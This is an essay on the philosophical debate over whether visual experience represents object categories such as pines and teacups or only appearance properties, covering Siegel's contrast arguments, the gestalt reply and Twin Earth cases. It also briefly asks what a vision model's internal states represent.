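# Does Perception Represent Object Categories or Only How Things Appear?

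## The question and the two main answers

The debate over rich and sparse content is central to the philosophy of perception. It concerns how much of what people learn by looking is part of seeing itself. Someone who looks at a pine tree usually comes to believe it is a pine. On the rich view, her perception represented it as a pine from the start. On the sparse view, perception supplied only a coloured, textured shape, and she then judged that it was a pine. The debate owes much of its present form to the philosopher Susanna Siegel. In her 2010 book *The Contents of Visual Experience*, by her own summary, she argues that people are visually conscious of what kind of thing an object is and of what causes what, as well as of colours and shapes.

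Alex Byrne, another philosopher, thinks Siegel is wrong. In *Rich or Thin?*, Siegel and Byrne (2015) each defend their own position, and Byrne begins with an example. A visitor to Siegel's office sees a Granny Smith on her desk. He comes to believe that the object is round and green, that it is an apple, that one could eat it, and that Siegel is fond of apples. Then a caterpillar crawls out, pushing a small plug of apple onto the floor, and he believes that the caterpillar caused the piece to fall and that the caterpillar is alive. He forms all six beliefs more or less immediately because of what he sees, and he would have formed none of them with his eyes shut.

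Siegel and Byrne agree that being green and round belongs to the content of the visitor's experience, because the experience would be inaccurate if the apple were not green or not round. They also agree that Susanna's fondness for apples does not belong to it, because if she hated them, the visitor would have a false belief but his experience would still be accurate. They disagree about the rest. Siegel holds that the content includes, or at least could include, that the thing is an apple, that it is edible, that the caterpillar causes the piece to fall and that the caterpillar is alive. Byrne holds that it includes none of these. If the thing on the desk were a wax apple, the visitor's experience might itself be inaccurate on Siegel's view, whereas on Byrne's he would see it accurately, as green and round, and then form a false belief about it.

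### Content as accuracy conditions

Perceptual content is what a perceptual state represents, and philosophers specify it by giving the conditions under which that state would be accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* distinguishes the contents of a bucket, which are the things inside it, from the contents of a newspaper, which are what its stories report. Perceptual content is like the newspaper's. If an experience of a grape is accurate only when the grape is green, the experience represents greenness.

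The claim that experiences can be accurate or inaccurate needs an argument. One argument appeals to people's intuitions about particular experiences. If a red fish looks blue, many would call the experience itself wrong, even if the viewer knows about the odd lighting and believes nothing false. These intuitions are better evidence than the fact that the senses can mislead people, as when someone looks into a mirror without realising it and may seem to see a fish in front of her when the fish is behind her. A car in a driveway can also mislead someone into thinking that a neighbour is home, but a car is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

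Some philosophers doubt that perceiving consists in representing the environment. They think it is a relation to the things perceived. Schellenberg (2017), in *In Defense of Perceptual Content*, calls them "austere relationalists" and counts John Campbell and Charles Travis among them. In one of Travis's examples, a diner sees Sid and Pia touch hands at the table and takes them to be lovers. Travis thinks that seeing only puts Sid and Pia in view, and that accuracy applies only to what the diner takes them to be doing. The question about apples still arises for relationalists, as a question about which properties of an object seeing can put in view. *Kind Properties and the Metaphysics of Perception* argues that relationalists who want to say that people experience things as belonging to kinds must accept that perception involves some representation.

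### The list, and the views it separates

Siegel distinguishes the two positions by whether perceptual content can go beyond colour, texture, spatial relations, shape (including volume), brightness and motion. The sparse view limits content to these appearance properties, which other writers call thin or low-level, while the rich view allows it to include others. Any other property counts as high-level, including category properties, which are properties of being a certain kind of thing, such as a pine, a teacup or an animal.

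Siegel admits that the list is "somewhat arbitrary", but gives three reasons for using it. First, early vision (the first stages of visual processing) computes these properties in humans and other animals, so they are plausibly part of experience. Second, people seem to perceive anything else partly by perceiving these properties. A softball spectator who has the impression that the bat sent the ball flying relies on seeing where the bat and ball are, and she can see each only because its colour and brightness distinguish it from the background. Third, the list omits most of what enters a person's instant impression of a scene (kinds, causes, character traits, opportunities for action), so it can be used to ask how much of that impression is part of visual experience.

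William Lycan has generalised the idea behind the softball case into a "Layering Thesis", on which experience often represents complex properties by representing simpler ones. *Lycan's Layering Thesis (2026)* asks whether this helps to decide which properties perception can represent. It probably does not help much, because defenders of the rich view can accept the layers and defenders of the sparse view can reply that the upper ones are judgements.

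Helton, in *Recent Issues in High-Level Perception*, grants that sorting properties by list looks unprincipled, since it doesn't explain the difference between low and high and leaves some properties unsorted. She thinks this does little harm, because the labels are shorthand for what philosophers have traditionally accepted as perceivable, and the debate is about which properties people do perceive, whatever they are called. Siegel points out a clear advantage of using a list, which is that it distinguishes the sparse view from the claim that experience presents only what the visual system detects. The visual system might detect faces or fear, in which case that claim could be true and the sparse view false.

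The sparse view is also called "thin", "conservative" or "low-level", and the rich view "liberal", "high-level" or sometimes "high-levelism". The sparse view has to hold for every experience, whereas the rich view needs only one high-level property that typical adults sometimes perceive. Defenders of the rich view disagree among themselves. Sacchi (2025), in *Against the Conceptualist Argument against Sensory Liberalism*, distinguishes sensory liberals, who hold that the felt character of seeing a high-level property can be purely sensory, from cognitive liberals, who deny this. Berger and Rosenthal (2025), in *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, argue that seeing a dog as a dog requires sensory qualities working together with a concept, which is the kind of representation used in thinking.

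Berger and Rosenthal also report a "growing consensus" that people perceive both low-level and high-level properties, which seems too strong. Helton counts a good number of philosophers who deny that people perceive any, or many, high-level properties, and one, Heather Logue, who thinks there is no fact of the matter. Başoğlu's *Appearance-Profile Fixation and Twin-Earth Arguments against High-Levelism* (2026) still describes a family of objections that many philosophers think threatens the rich view.

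The answer also matters outside the philosophy of perception. Many philosophers think that our beliefs about the world are ultimately justified by perceptual experience. If experience represents only colours, shapes and the like, they have to explain how such limited content can justify so many beliefs about apples and people. Helton adds that on a rich view, perception could explain more of what people do. For example, someone who washes her hands compulsively might be misperceiving them as unclean, without having any pathological belief.

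### First arguments on each side

Siegel begins with an example. Elevator doors open, and the man inside tenses, clutches his belongings and avoids the newcomer's eyes. He looks scared. A defender of the rich view can simply say that the newcomer's visual experience presents the man as scared. A defender of the sparse view has three options. She can look for a set of appearance properties that all and only scared people have. She can settle for a set of properties that make someone look scared whenever he visually appears to have them. Or she can deny that looking scared is ever wholly a matter of visual experience, which Siegel finds hard to believe.

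Siegel's example of a knife slicing bread is harder to answer. The knife's motion and the slice's gradual separation from the loaf are appearance properties, and they are compatible with the slice moving the knife. Yet the knife plainly looks like it is cutting the bread. The sparse view implies that our conscious visual experience leaves open which is moving which, and Siegel doubts that anyone has such an experience.

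Byrne largely dismisses edibility, because the visible signs of it vary by place and season, but he accepts that there is a case for the causing and the being alive on his apple list. In the "launching effect", which the psychologist Albert Michotte studied, one ball moves up to a second, which then moves off. If the second ball moves at once, the first seems to make it move; if there is a short delay, the viewer sees only one event and then another. Byrne thinks the effect may well be perceptual, but he disputes that vision must therefore represent causation. Vision might instead represent a complicated pattern of positions and timings, all of them appearance properties, that usually accompanies causation. He appeals to parsimony, arguing that vision already groups things by appearance and that, if this explains the data, there is no need to credit it with more. The argument depends on whether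 grouping by appearance does explain the data, which has to be checked case by case.

### Why "sees" and "looks" do not settle it

Asking people what they see cannot settle the question, as Byrne shows by changing the elevator story. The newcomer is now a philosopher on her way to a conference book exhibit, where she plans to kill her publisher. The man in the elevator sees that she is nervous. He also sees her going to the book exhibit, although he doesn't know she is going there, and he sees a philosopher who intends to commit murder. All of these reports are true, and both sides can accept them.

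Asking how the woman looks doesn't help either, because a defender of the sparse view can agree that she looks scary, nervous, middle-aged and perhaps Scandinavian. Byrne also doesn't think that "looks" has a special sense reserved for appearances. On his view, she looks scary, pale and small to the man, and there is no sense of the word in which she looks pale and small but not scary. Siegel instead thinks the trouble is that "look" can denote too many things, so she uses a technical vocabulary of "properties presented in experience". She sees nothing suspicious in needing one, since people can see properties that English has no name for, such as the shape that a briefcase's visible surfaces make from where someone is standing.

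### Experience or the output of a module

Byrne wants the technical vocabulary explained, and he explains it through illusion. People who have never met the word "veridical" know what a visual illusion is and can recognise new ones, so they can also understand the opposite, an experience that gets things right. He then connects illusion with the hypothesis, from Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*, that vision contains a module, a fast, mandatory process that the subject's beliefs cannot alter. For example, two equal lines that look unequal still look unequal to someone who has measured them. If vision does contain such a module, Byrne proposes, an illusion occurs exactly when the module's output is false, and the debate is about what those outputs concern. Suppose an expert mistakes a fake Royal Albert teacup for a real one. He suffers an illusion if his visual module misclassifies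 the cup, but merely has a false belief if the mistake arises at a later stage.

Modularity does not by itself support the sparse view. Fodor thought the module's outputs include basic categories such as dog and apple, but not narrower ones such as French poodle or Granny Smith.

Siegel objects that this changes the subject. Perceptual experience is defined by its phenomenal character, or what it is like for the perceiver, while a module is defined by how it works. That definition doesn't guarantee that a module's outputs are conscious, or that they include everything that is conscious. In her example, a banana-shaped patch can look yellower than a patch of the same colour with another shape, which suggests that colour processing is not sealed off from shape processing. This is no reason to deny that people experience colour. She therefore thinks we have to know which states are experiences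 before vision science can bear on what they present. Her own method, the phenomenal contrast argument, is to take two experiences that feel different, such as seeing a forest before and after learning to recognise pines, and look for the best explanation of the difference.

Byrne answers with an argument that assumes a visual module whose outputs concern only appearance properties:

- Things cannot look different without a difference in the module's outputs.
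- Experiences cannot present different properties unless things look different.
- If the rich view is true, two experiences can differ in the high-level properties they present while presenting the same appearance properties.

The first two premises imply that any difference in presented properties brings a difference in outputs, and by assumption the outputs concern only appearance properties. So the difference that the rich view allows could never occur. The argument depends mainly on the first premise, which Byrne expects Siegel to deny. That premise does not follow from the idea of a module, and anyone who thinks that visual experience draws on more than the module will reject it. Byrne says he will give up the sparse view if some outputs turn out to be rich.

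His use of modules also depends on how much thought can influence vision. Cognitive penetration is the direct influence of beliefs, desires or knowledge on what perception represents. It would occur, for example, if a man's belief that bananas are yellow made them look yellower to him, and not just by redirecting his attention. Many experiments seem to show such effects, but Byrne thinks most of them are unsound. One suggested that doorways look narrower to people holding a long rod, but Firestone and Scholl later found that the participants had probably been responding as they thought the task required. Siegel replies that a scattered list of rebuttals leaves out productive research on how memory and past experience shape vision.

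The rich view is independent of cognitive penetration. As Helton explains, people might have an innate capacity to perceive some categories, which experience tunes in childhood and later beliefs do not affect. Toribio, in *Visual experience*, calls visual experience "rich but impenetrable". Conversely, beliefs might change the colours people see without adding any categories to what they perceive.

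### Two questions, and which of them suits a machine

In *Philosophy of perception*, his introduction to the volume in which the exchange appeared, Nanay says he thinks the debate treats "two very different disputes" as one. The first is about which properties show up in conscious experience. The second is about which properties a perceptual system's representations, conscious or not, attribute to things. He expects the answers to differ, and he has evidence that conscious and unconscious content can differ. In some size illusions, a person consciously sees an object as one size, but when she reaches for it, her grip fits a size closer to the true one.

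The two questions also call for different evidence. We can investigate what a visual system represents by asking what it must represent for that hand, for example, to make its fine adjustments. Disagreements about what an experience is like are much harder to settle, because two people can give different reports with no obvious way to decide between them.

Philosophers who agree on one of these questions can disagree on another. Sacchi, in *The representational and phenomenal richness of perceptual experience*, reports that most conservatives accept that perception represents high-level properties and deny only that these contribute to phenomenal character. Evidence that some part of the visual system represents faces or animals would therefore be compatible with their view, but it would be a problem for Byrne, who denies that even the module's outputs concern such kinds.

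We can ask Nanay's second question, about representation, of a vision model (a computer program trained to process images) without asking the one about experience. Siegel's question starts from conscious visual experience, so asking it of a program assumes that the program has such experience. Asking what the program's internal states represent does not. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI (2026)*, a framework for assessing AI systems, lists object recognition under "high-level visual perception" and defines it as an ability to identify and categorise the objects in a scene. But the ability to sort objects does not show what a program represents. A program could separate apples from pears by shape and colour alone, and get nearly all of them right, without representing anything as an apple. To decide whether it represents apples, we need a theory of content, which explains what makes an internal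 state represent one property rather than another.

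## Learning to recognise pine trees

Siegel's best-known example of a phenomenal contrast concerns a woodcutter who has to cut down all the pine trees in a forest. At first he can't tell the pines from similar trees, but after looking at a great many trees he can spot a pine at a glance. Siegel (2006), in *Which Properties are Represented in Perception?*, argued that perception can represent properties such as being a pine, and she returned to the example in her 2010 book. Suppose the woodcutter looks at the same tree before and after he learns, from the same place and in the same light. Most philosophers who discuss the case agree that the two experiences feel different to him. Siegel thinks the best explanation is that only his later visual experience represents the tree as a pine.

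It might seem simpler to ask the woodcutter what his experience represents, but people are poor judges of that. Jagnow (2015), in *Can We See Natural Kind Properties?*, gives the example of a coin seen from an angle. Some philosophers hold that it looks round, some that it looks elliptical and some that it looks both, and the dispute goes back at least to Bertrand Russell in 1912. The method that Siegel, in *The Contents of Visual Experience*, adopts therefore makes little use of introspection. The woodcutter has to notice only that his two experiences differ. The rest is argument, and it has four steps:

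- The woodcutter's overall experience of the tree differs before and after he learns to recognise pines.
- If his overall experience differs, so does his visual experience.
- If his visual experience differs, it differs in content, which is to say in what it represents.
- If it differs in content, the difference is that the later experience represents the tree as a pine.

The learner's overall experience includes everything in his consciousness at the time, including any thoughts and moods, while his visual experience is only the part that consists in seeing. Siegel makes the same argument about someone who learns to read Russian and someone who learns that a certain facial expression means doubt.

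### Thoughts, familiarity and attention

Few philosophers deny that the woodcutter's overall experience changes, but how he learns seems to matter. Speaks (2006), in *Which properties can be part of the content of experience?*, reports an argument that Siegel drew from remarks by Robert Stalnaker. Someone who doesn't know eucalyptus trees looks at one, and a friend tells her what it is. Looking at the tree feels no different afterwards. If her experience did not represent a eucalyptus before the friend spoke, and if experiences that feel the same have the same content, then it still does not represent one.

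One of Siegel's answers is that the experience may have represented the kind all along, because the viewer could have formed a concept of it just by pointing at the tree. But if an untrained viewer's experience can already represent the kind, it is hard to see why the woodcutter's experience in the pine example should start to do so only after training. Speaks prefers to deny that experiences that feel the same must have the same content. Siegel could accept that, since her own argument needs only the claim that experiences that feel different have different contents.

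The woodcutter's thoughts might also explain the change. After training he judges that the tree is a pine, and perhaps that judgement has a feel of its own. Siegel replies that the difference would remain even if he knew he was hallucinating the forest and so didn't judge that any pine was there. Her opponent could appeal instead to a thought that the woodcutter entertains without accepting. Siegel says that the difference can occur without any such explicit thought. Speaks finds this plausible but wonders whether she has given any argument for it. Siegel also rejects the suggestion that training, like drink or depression, alters the background to everything he experiences. Speaks agrees with her that an ability to recognise pines isn't much like a mood.

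Prinz (2012), in *Siegel's get rich quick scheme*, doesn't believe that thoughts have a feel of their own, so he looks for other explanations of the change in experience. A trained viewer may imagine the smell of pine, the touch of its needles or the sound of the word. When someone learns to read Russian, bewilderment gives way to familiarity, and she may hear the words in her head. Part of the change may be unconscious. Knowing what a sentence means alters the inferences a reader draws from it, and when she asks herself whether the page seems different, she may pick up on those effects and answer yes. Siegel's point about hallucinated trees does not count against these suggestions, because someone who knows that a forest is unreal can still imagine its smell.

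Even if the change is visual, it might not be a change in content, because the sight of a pine might now bring a feeling of familiarity that represents nothing. According to Speaks, Siegel replies that such a feeling always represents something as familiar. That seems right, and since being familiar is not a colour or a shape, an experience that represents it goes beyond the sparse list. But Siegel wants to show that experience represents kinds, and the woodcutter's experience could represent the tree as familiar without representing what kind of tree it is.

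Trained people also look at trees differently. Prinz suggests that the woodcutter now attends to conical outlines and needle-shaped foliage. This may change which properties his experience represents, or it may only make his experience of the same properties sharper and more intense. Siegel answers, in her exchange with Byrne, that a person always attends to something, whether an object, a part of it, a region or a property. If the woodcutter attends to the foliage, we can still ask what properties his experience presents it as having. She concludes that shifts of attention favour neither side. But that is a bigger problem for her than for her opponents, because she is arguing that representing the category best explains the contrast, and she hasn't shown this if closer attention to the needles explains it equally well.

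### A pine-tree shape instead of a pine

On the most developed rival explanation, the woodcutter's visual experience and its content both change, as Siegel claims, but what he comes to see is a shape. As Siegel herself describes the proposal, he starts to experience a complex of leaf shape, trunk shape, branch shape and the overall shape of the tree. Philosophers call such a complex a shape gestalt. It is an appearance property, so a defender of the sparse view can accept it.

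Byrne explains the difference between a gestalt and a category with English teacups, which vary less than pines do. Someone who has never come across a teacup has to ask what it is. Later she recognises teacups immediately, and Byrne grants for the sake of argument that they now look different to her. She may have come to see them as teacups, or only as having the gestalt, which is the shape and size of a typical teacup. A rock might by chance have exactly that shape and size, but it would not be a teacup, because teacups exist only where people have a practice of drinking tea. A badly damaged teacup is still a teacup, even though it no longer has the gestalt.

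Any teacup that people can recognise by sight has the teacup gestalt, and very few other things do. The philosopher Ned Block calls being a teacup and having that gestalt "recognitionally coextensive" properties. So we can't tell from people's ordinary success at spotting teacups or pines which property their experience represents, since someone who saw only the gestalt would pick out almost the same objects as someone who saw the category.

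Block and the philosopher Tyler Burge think perception probably does not present the property of being a teacup. Voltolini (2026) reports in *The N&S Conditions for a Higher-level Property to Be Perceivable* that Burge also denies that people can perceive the property of being a pine, because he considers it a hidden essence of the kind science ascribes to things. Voltolini warns against settling such questions by brain activity alone, because a property may be perceptible even if no specific activity occurs in the perceptual areas of a person's brain when she grasps it.

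Siegel has two objections to the gestalt explanation, though she regards neither as decisive. One is that pines vary, so any shape they all share must be fairly abstract. Other things will then share it too, just as a typical handgun, drill and hairdryer share a shape. The more abstract the shape, the more likely the woodcutter's experience represented it before he trained, in which case the shape can't explain what changed.

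Byrne does not find it hard to distinguish teacups from similar objects by appearance, because teacups have small bases, unlike mugs, and are lower and wider than coffee cups. Prinz argues more generally that if people can recognise a kind by looking, its members must have some arrangement of visible features that identifies them, or at least makes a good guess possible.

Jagnow goes further and says what a shape gestalt is. He starts from an outline drawing that people can see either as a chef or as a dog. When a viewer switches from one to the other, the lines stay the same, but the viewer divides the drawing into different parts. The chef's hat is a single part, but for someone who sees a dog, the same area consists of a leg, a tail and a piece of the trunk. The chef's nose becomes another leg. No part of the drawing is recognisable by itself, and the switch happens all at once, since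 nobody can see a protrusion as a dog's leg without seeing the whole drawing as a dog. Jagnow therefore takes a shape gestalt to be a structure of parts within a whole, together with the rough outlines of the whole and of each part.

Jagnow infers that a handgun, a drill and a hairdryer have different gestalts. The example isn't ideal for him, because each is roughly a barrel on a handle, so any difference has to lie mostly in the outlines of their parts. His stronger reply is that a novice may not yet be able to see the pine's gestalt, even if other things share it. To see the drawing as a dog, the visual system has to divide up the lines using stored information about how dogs are put together. Jagnow cites evidence that information travels back from brain areas associated with memory to earlier visual areas. The woodcutter may have to gather similar information about pines gradually, over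 many sightings. The shape was in front of him from the start, but he may have learned to pick it out only as he learned to recognise pines.

Siegel's other objection is that some contrasts seem to involve no change in the shapes seen. Someone has often seen a friend's face contort in a certain way, and one day she realises that it expresses doubt. The face may then look different to her, and it seems implausible that she must be seeing new colours or shapes in it. Jagnow replies that she may be seeing a new gestalt, or that the difference may lie in her thoughts or emotions. He adds that even if she does see doubt, it wouldn't follow that anyone sees natural kinds. Byrne wants a demonstration that the face looks different while its visible shapes look the same, and complains that Siegel doesn't supply one. Siegel herself claims only that learning what the expression means could plausibly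 change how the face looks, not that it always does.

Written text may be a better example than faces. Speaks points out that a person can scrutinise all the letters of a text before she can read it, which makes it hard to claim that she sees new shapes afterwards. But Speaks may underestimate what practice does. Prinz cites evidence that readers take in familiar words as single visual units rather than as assemblies of parts, which is the sort of regrouping Jagnow describes.

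Prinz also thinks the example would prove too much. Words can stand for almost anything, so if learning a word added its meaning to visual experience, people could visually experience almost anything. He imagines a teacher who asks students to raise their hands if they are hungry, then if they are married, then if they are Kantians. The raised hands mean something different each time, but it would be very odd if being a Kantian had its own visual feel. Siegel could say that only some kinds of learning change how things look, but then she needs a principled way to say which.

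### Looking for a contrast that shape cannot explain

Jagnow argues that to show gestalts leave something out, a defender of the rich view needs two visual experiences that clearly feel different. The two must represent different categories but the same appearance properties, including gestalts. He looks for such a pair and doesn't find one. In one of his cases, a red bird disappears behind a screen with a small hole, so a person sees only a red dot. She sees the dot as part of a red bird before she learns to recognise cardinals, and as part of a cardinal afterwards. Jagnow doubts that she could say with any confidence that the two experiences feel different.

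Jagnow's other case involves two species of salamander, one from eastern Mexico and one from southern Mexico, that look identical and were told apart by DNA tests. He thinks it implausible that a zoologist who knows this would have experiences that clearly differ in how they feel when she sees one of each side by side. He assumes that she visually recognises each animal as a member of its own species, but this is doubtful, because she could know which is which only from a label or from where it sits. A defender of the rich view can also reply that her visual experience represents both simply as salamanders. The cardinal is the better case, although Jagnow admits that it depends on intuitions that others may not share.

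A harder case for Jagnow is a walker who mistakes a longish, lifeless, snake-shaped object on the path for a snake, gets a shock, and then realises her mistake. The gestalt stays the same, but her overall experience surely changes. Jagnow replies that her visual system may first categorise the object as a snake and then as something inanimate, without either categorisation being part of her visual experience. If the categorisations feel like anything, they may feel the way thoughts do. This reply protects the sparse view of experience, but Byrne could not accept it, because it allows the visual system itself to represent snakes.

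Jagnow claims only that gestalts explain the contrasts as well as categories do. Siegel has said that critics of an argument like hers must offer a better explanation, not just another one. She is right that a merely conceivable rival doesn't undermine her argument, since every explanation has one. But if a rival explains the contrasts equally well, then hers is not the best explanation, and the contrasts give no reason to prefer it.

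### Greebles and groobles

Byrne thinks the gestalt explanation is better, and he argues for it with greebles, objects that psychologists invented to study recognition. People can train themselves to recognise greebles, and Byrne supposes that greebles then look different to them. Their experience may now represent the objects as greebles. But a greeble is just an object with parts of certain shapes in a certain arrangement, so the category and the gestalt are the same property. The trained person therefore sees nothing richer than a gestalt, and the change in how greebles look is compatible with the sparse view.

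Suppose that the greebles people usually come across are fungi, which Byrne calls groobles, though some groobles lack the greeble shape and some things with that shape are not groobles. Someone who knows nothing about greebles or groobles learns to recognise groobles, and they come to look different to her. Like the person in the greeble case, she has looked at greeble-shaped things until she can pick them out. Seeing the shape was enough to explain the change in that case. Byrne thinks it is enough here too, and that it would be extravagant to add that she also sees the things as groobles.

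Byrne constructs a case that Siegel could use in response, modelled on the doubtful face. A person learns to recognise greebles while believing that they have no more in common than cubes do. Her experience already represents the greeble shape. Then she discovers that typical greebles are fungi, and soon she effortlessly takes each one for a grooble on sight. If greebles now look different to her once again, the shape cannot be the reason, because she saw the same shape before the discovery. Her experience must have come to represent them as groobles, and the rich view would be true.

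Byrne denies that greebles would look different to a person who has only learned a new fact about them. If her knowledge altered how they look, that would be cognitive penetration, and Byrne sees little reason to think that vision is open to it. But he accepts that a visual module may change over time with the inputs it receives, so he can allow that training through long exposure alters how things look without any influence from belief.

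If pines look different to the woodcutter because he has looked at so many of them, a new gestalt explains the change without appeal to the category. If they look different because he knows that they are pines, the explanation requires cognitive penetration. In a doctoral dissertation, Piatti (2016) also argues that the rich view is plausible only if cognitive penetration occurs, a claim that Toribio denies.

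Siegel replies that her method does not depend on what produces a contrast. A person's experience can come to present groobles whether the change came from a module, from practice or from something she read. Siegel is right, and Byrne's argument implies as much, since he accepts that a further change in how greebles look would show that the rich view is correct. But she can't use such a change as evidence until someone shows that it happens. Byrne rules it out because he doubts that knowledge penetrates vision, while Siegel finds such changes plausible. Neither offers an experiment on anything like the grooble case.

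Byrne also assumes that exposure and knowledge are easy to separate, but in real learning they often aren't. The woodcutter probably needed someone to tell him which trees were pines. Burnston (2021) treats perceptual learning as a test case for whether knowledge affects perception. In 1988 the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that if perceptual systems are plastic, knowledge is likely to infiltrate them. Other people's labels might direct the woodcutter's visual system towards the features that matter, even if his beliefs don't affect his perception at the moment he looks. That would blur Byrne's distinction, but it would not by itself support Siegel's view, because the result might still be a gestalt.

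Siegel gives another argument, about causation, that might also be applied to pines. She argues that an experience presents a property if it comes from a process that activates a sensitivity to that property and nothing about how the experience feels rules out its presenting it. The woodcutter's visual system has become sensitive to pines, in that pines reliably trigger his recognition. But it has also become sensitive to their gestalt, so by the same reasoning his experience would present the gestalt too. The argument might show that his experience presents both the category and the gestalt, but it does not make the category any more useful in explaining the contrast.

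Siegel may have a stronger case with social categories. When someone is struck by the fact that the man in the elevator is white, Siegel thinks it more plausible that the possibilities for action associated with that category stand out to them than that only a cluster of appearances does. She doesn't insist that such cases prove the rich view, and even if they did, they would leave open whether anyone sees pines as pines.

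### What seeing a kind might add

Defenders of the rich view have offered many arguments that experience represents categories, but have said very little about what such experience is like. In *Let sleeping dogs lie*, Ashby (2025) thinks this gap invites the worry that the rich view is a defunct research programme, unable to answer the questions it raises. Başoğlu discusses this worry as the "No Progress" objection.

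Ashby's own answer starts from amodal completion. When a cat is behind a picket fence, only strips of it are visible, yet people experience a whole cat. Ashby argues that perceptual experience can complete a stereotype in much the same way. Objects of a kind have stereotypical features and behaviours and offer stereotypical opportunities for action, but only some of these are apparent at any one time. A sleeping dog, for example, is not running or wagging its tail. On Ashby's account, someone who sees it as a dog may still experience it as having more of the dog stereotype than it currently shows, and what it is like to see it as a dog depends on this completion. In Başoğlu's summary, the character of the experience depends on how the visible and completed parts of the stereotype fit together as the perspective and viewing conditions vary.

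On Ashby's account, the woodcutter would, after training, experience more than the side of the tree that faces him. His experience might also fill in what pines are typically like, such as how the needles feel or how the branches continue at the back. This claim is more definite than saying only that he sees the tree as a pine. It also brings the rich view closer to its rivals, because hidden branches and the feel of needles are shapes and textures, and Prinz has already proposed that a trained viewer imagines such things. If completion adds only further appearance properties, a defender of the sparse view can accept it and say that the woodcutter experiences a fuller gestalt. Ashby's account supports the rich view only if either experience also fills in things that are not appearances, such as what the object is good for, or completing a stereotype in the right way amounts to representing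 the kind.

Berger and Rosenthal avoid this problem because, on their account, a category adds a concept to the sensory qualities. A defender of the sparse view will ask why what concepts contribute should count as perception rather than thought.

### What the contrast establishes about experience

Prinz accepts that experience can represent pines, but denies that this adds anything to what the experience is like. On his view, a person who sees a tiger visually experiences only stripes and a tiger-like contour. The experience comes to represent a tiger because she uses it to detect tigers and draw inferences about them. Prinz calls this position Phenomenal Modesty. Siegel needs to refute it because a contrast argument is about how experiences feel.

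One of Prinz's reasons for preferring this view comes from a brain-imaging experiment that Vuilleumier and colleagues published in 2002, in which people saw a series of objects while a scanner measured their brain activity. Activity in visual areas fell when the same object appeared again, even from a new angle. When a differently shaped member of the same category appeared instead, such as a closed umbrella after an open one, activity fell only in the frontal operculum, which is not usually considered a visual area. Prinz concludes that the visual system probably doesn't represent kinds, by which he must mean kinds apart from their typical appearances. The evidence is fairly weak, since a single experiment can easily miss an effect. It also concerns what the visual system represents, so to reach a conclusion about experience, Prinz has to assume that people visually experience only what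 that system represents.

Prinz's other reason is that people can experience uncontroversial visual qualities in isolation, as when a uniform red field fills their view, but nobody can visually experience the property of being a pine without also experiencing a shape. He takes this as a sign that being a pine is not a visual quality. Siegel can easily reply, because on her view people see a pine partly by seeing its shape, as in the softball case. Similarly, nobody denies that people see shapes, even though they see them only through differences in colour or brightness.

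These arguments don't refute the rich view, but Siegel's contrasts don't establish it either. Prinz recommends a "Scotch verdict" of not proven, which seems fair for pines. Başoğlu still finds it plausible that a pine expert's high-level experience changes while her low-level experience stays the same, but someone who believes in gestalts will deny this. The woodcutter example gives us good reason to think that training changes what it is like to look at a tree, and some reason to think that part of the change is visual. But the woodcutter would notice the same change whether he had come to see pines as pines or to see a shape that pines have and the other trees in the forest lack. To tell these apart, we would need a case in which the category changes while the gestalt stays the same, or one in which a person still sees the gestalt but has lost the category.

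## Plastic pines and Twin Earth

Philosophers have imagined cases in which the category changes but the gestalt stays the same. In the 1970s Hilary Putnam described Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. Nobody can tell the two liquids apart without chemistry, which neither Oscar, who lives on Earth, nor his double on Twin Earth has studied. Putnam argued that Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O and his double's to XYZ, although the two men are alike on the inside. His example supports externalism about content, the view that what people's words and thoughts are about depends partly on their surroundings. According to *What Externalists Should Say About Dry Earth*, externalism has become widely accepted because of intuitions about such planets.

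The example works at least as well with trees as with water. Oscar's body is mostly water, so he and his double can't be exactly alike in the water version, but the trees can differ without any difference between their bodies. Suppose the trees on Twin Earth that look like pines belong to an unrelated species. Prinz says that if he moved there, and his experiences of pines became experiences of twin-pines, he "wouldn't notice any difference".

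Sacchi describes how the philosopher Richard Price uses a similar case against the rich view. Oscar learns to recognise tomatoes, and they come to look different to him than before. His double learns to recognise twin-tomatoes, which look the same as tomatoes but have a different inner structure, and their look changes for him in exactly the same way. If this new look consisted in the fruit's appearing to be a tomato, the double would have an illusion whenever he saw a twin-tomato. If it consisted in the fruit's appearing to be a twin-tomato, Oscar would have an illusion whenever he saw a tomato. Price sees no reason to attribute an illusion to either of them, so he concludes that the new look consists in neither.

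### Built places that look natural

Tim Bayne defends the rich view, and in 2016 he described a version of the case in order to answer it. On his Twin Earth, built environments look the way natural environments look here, and natural ones look the way built ones look here. An Earthling looks at a forest while a Twin-Earthling looks at a street that has the same look at a glance. Başoğlu sets out the argument that critics of the rich view draw from this:

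- The two experiences feel the same, at least as far as the overall visual impression of the scene goes.
- Experiences that feel the same represent the same properties.
- Neither person is misperceiving.

The first two premises imply that the two experiences have the same content. If that content included being a natural place, the Twin-Earthling would be wrong about his street, and if it included being a built place, the Earthling would be wrong about her forest. The third premise rules out both. So the shared content must be something the street and the forest have in common, such as a certain layout and texture. The argument concerns conscious experience, so a critic could accept it and still think that the two people's visual systems represent different kinds of place.

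Someone could deny the third premise, but she would have to say which of the two people is wrong, and any choice looks arbitrary.

### The same feel with different contents

Siegel and Bayne deny the second premise instead. Siegel (2013), in *Replies to Campbell, Prinz, and Travis*, allows that representing pines rather than twin-pines may make no difference to what an experience is like. Bayne says the same about the high-level properties in his example. On their view, two people's experiences can feel exactly alike even though one represents a natural place and the other a built one. Both experiences are then accurate, so the argument fails.

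Bayne had already given a more detailed reply for kinds such as pines in *Perception and the Reach of Phenomenal Content* (2009), which argues that high-level categories contribute directly to what perceptual experience is like. As Sacchi explains Bayne's answer to Twin Earth, the two duplicates share a mode of presentation, a condition that a property must meet for the experience to represent it. The condition might be "whatever normally causes experiences that feel like this", which being a pine meets on Earth and being a twin-pine meets on Twin Earth. Sacchi doubts that this makes the pine itself available in experience, since the feel of the experience determines only the condition. Bayne seems to have seen the difficulty. In 2016 he added that an experience's character can reflect a property "weakly", without guaranteeing that the experience represents it, but he says little about what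 this involves.

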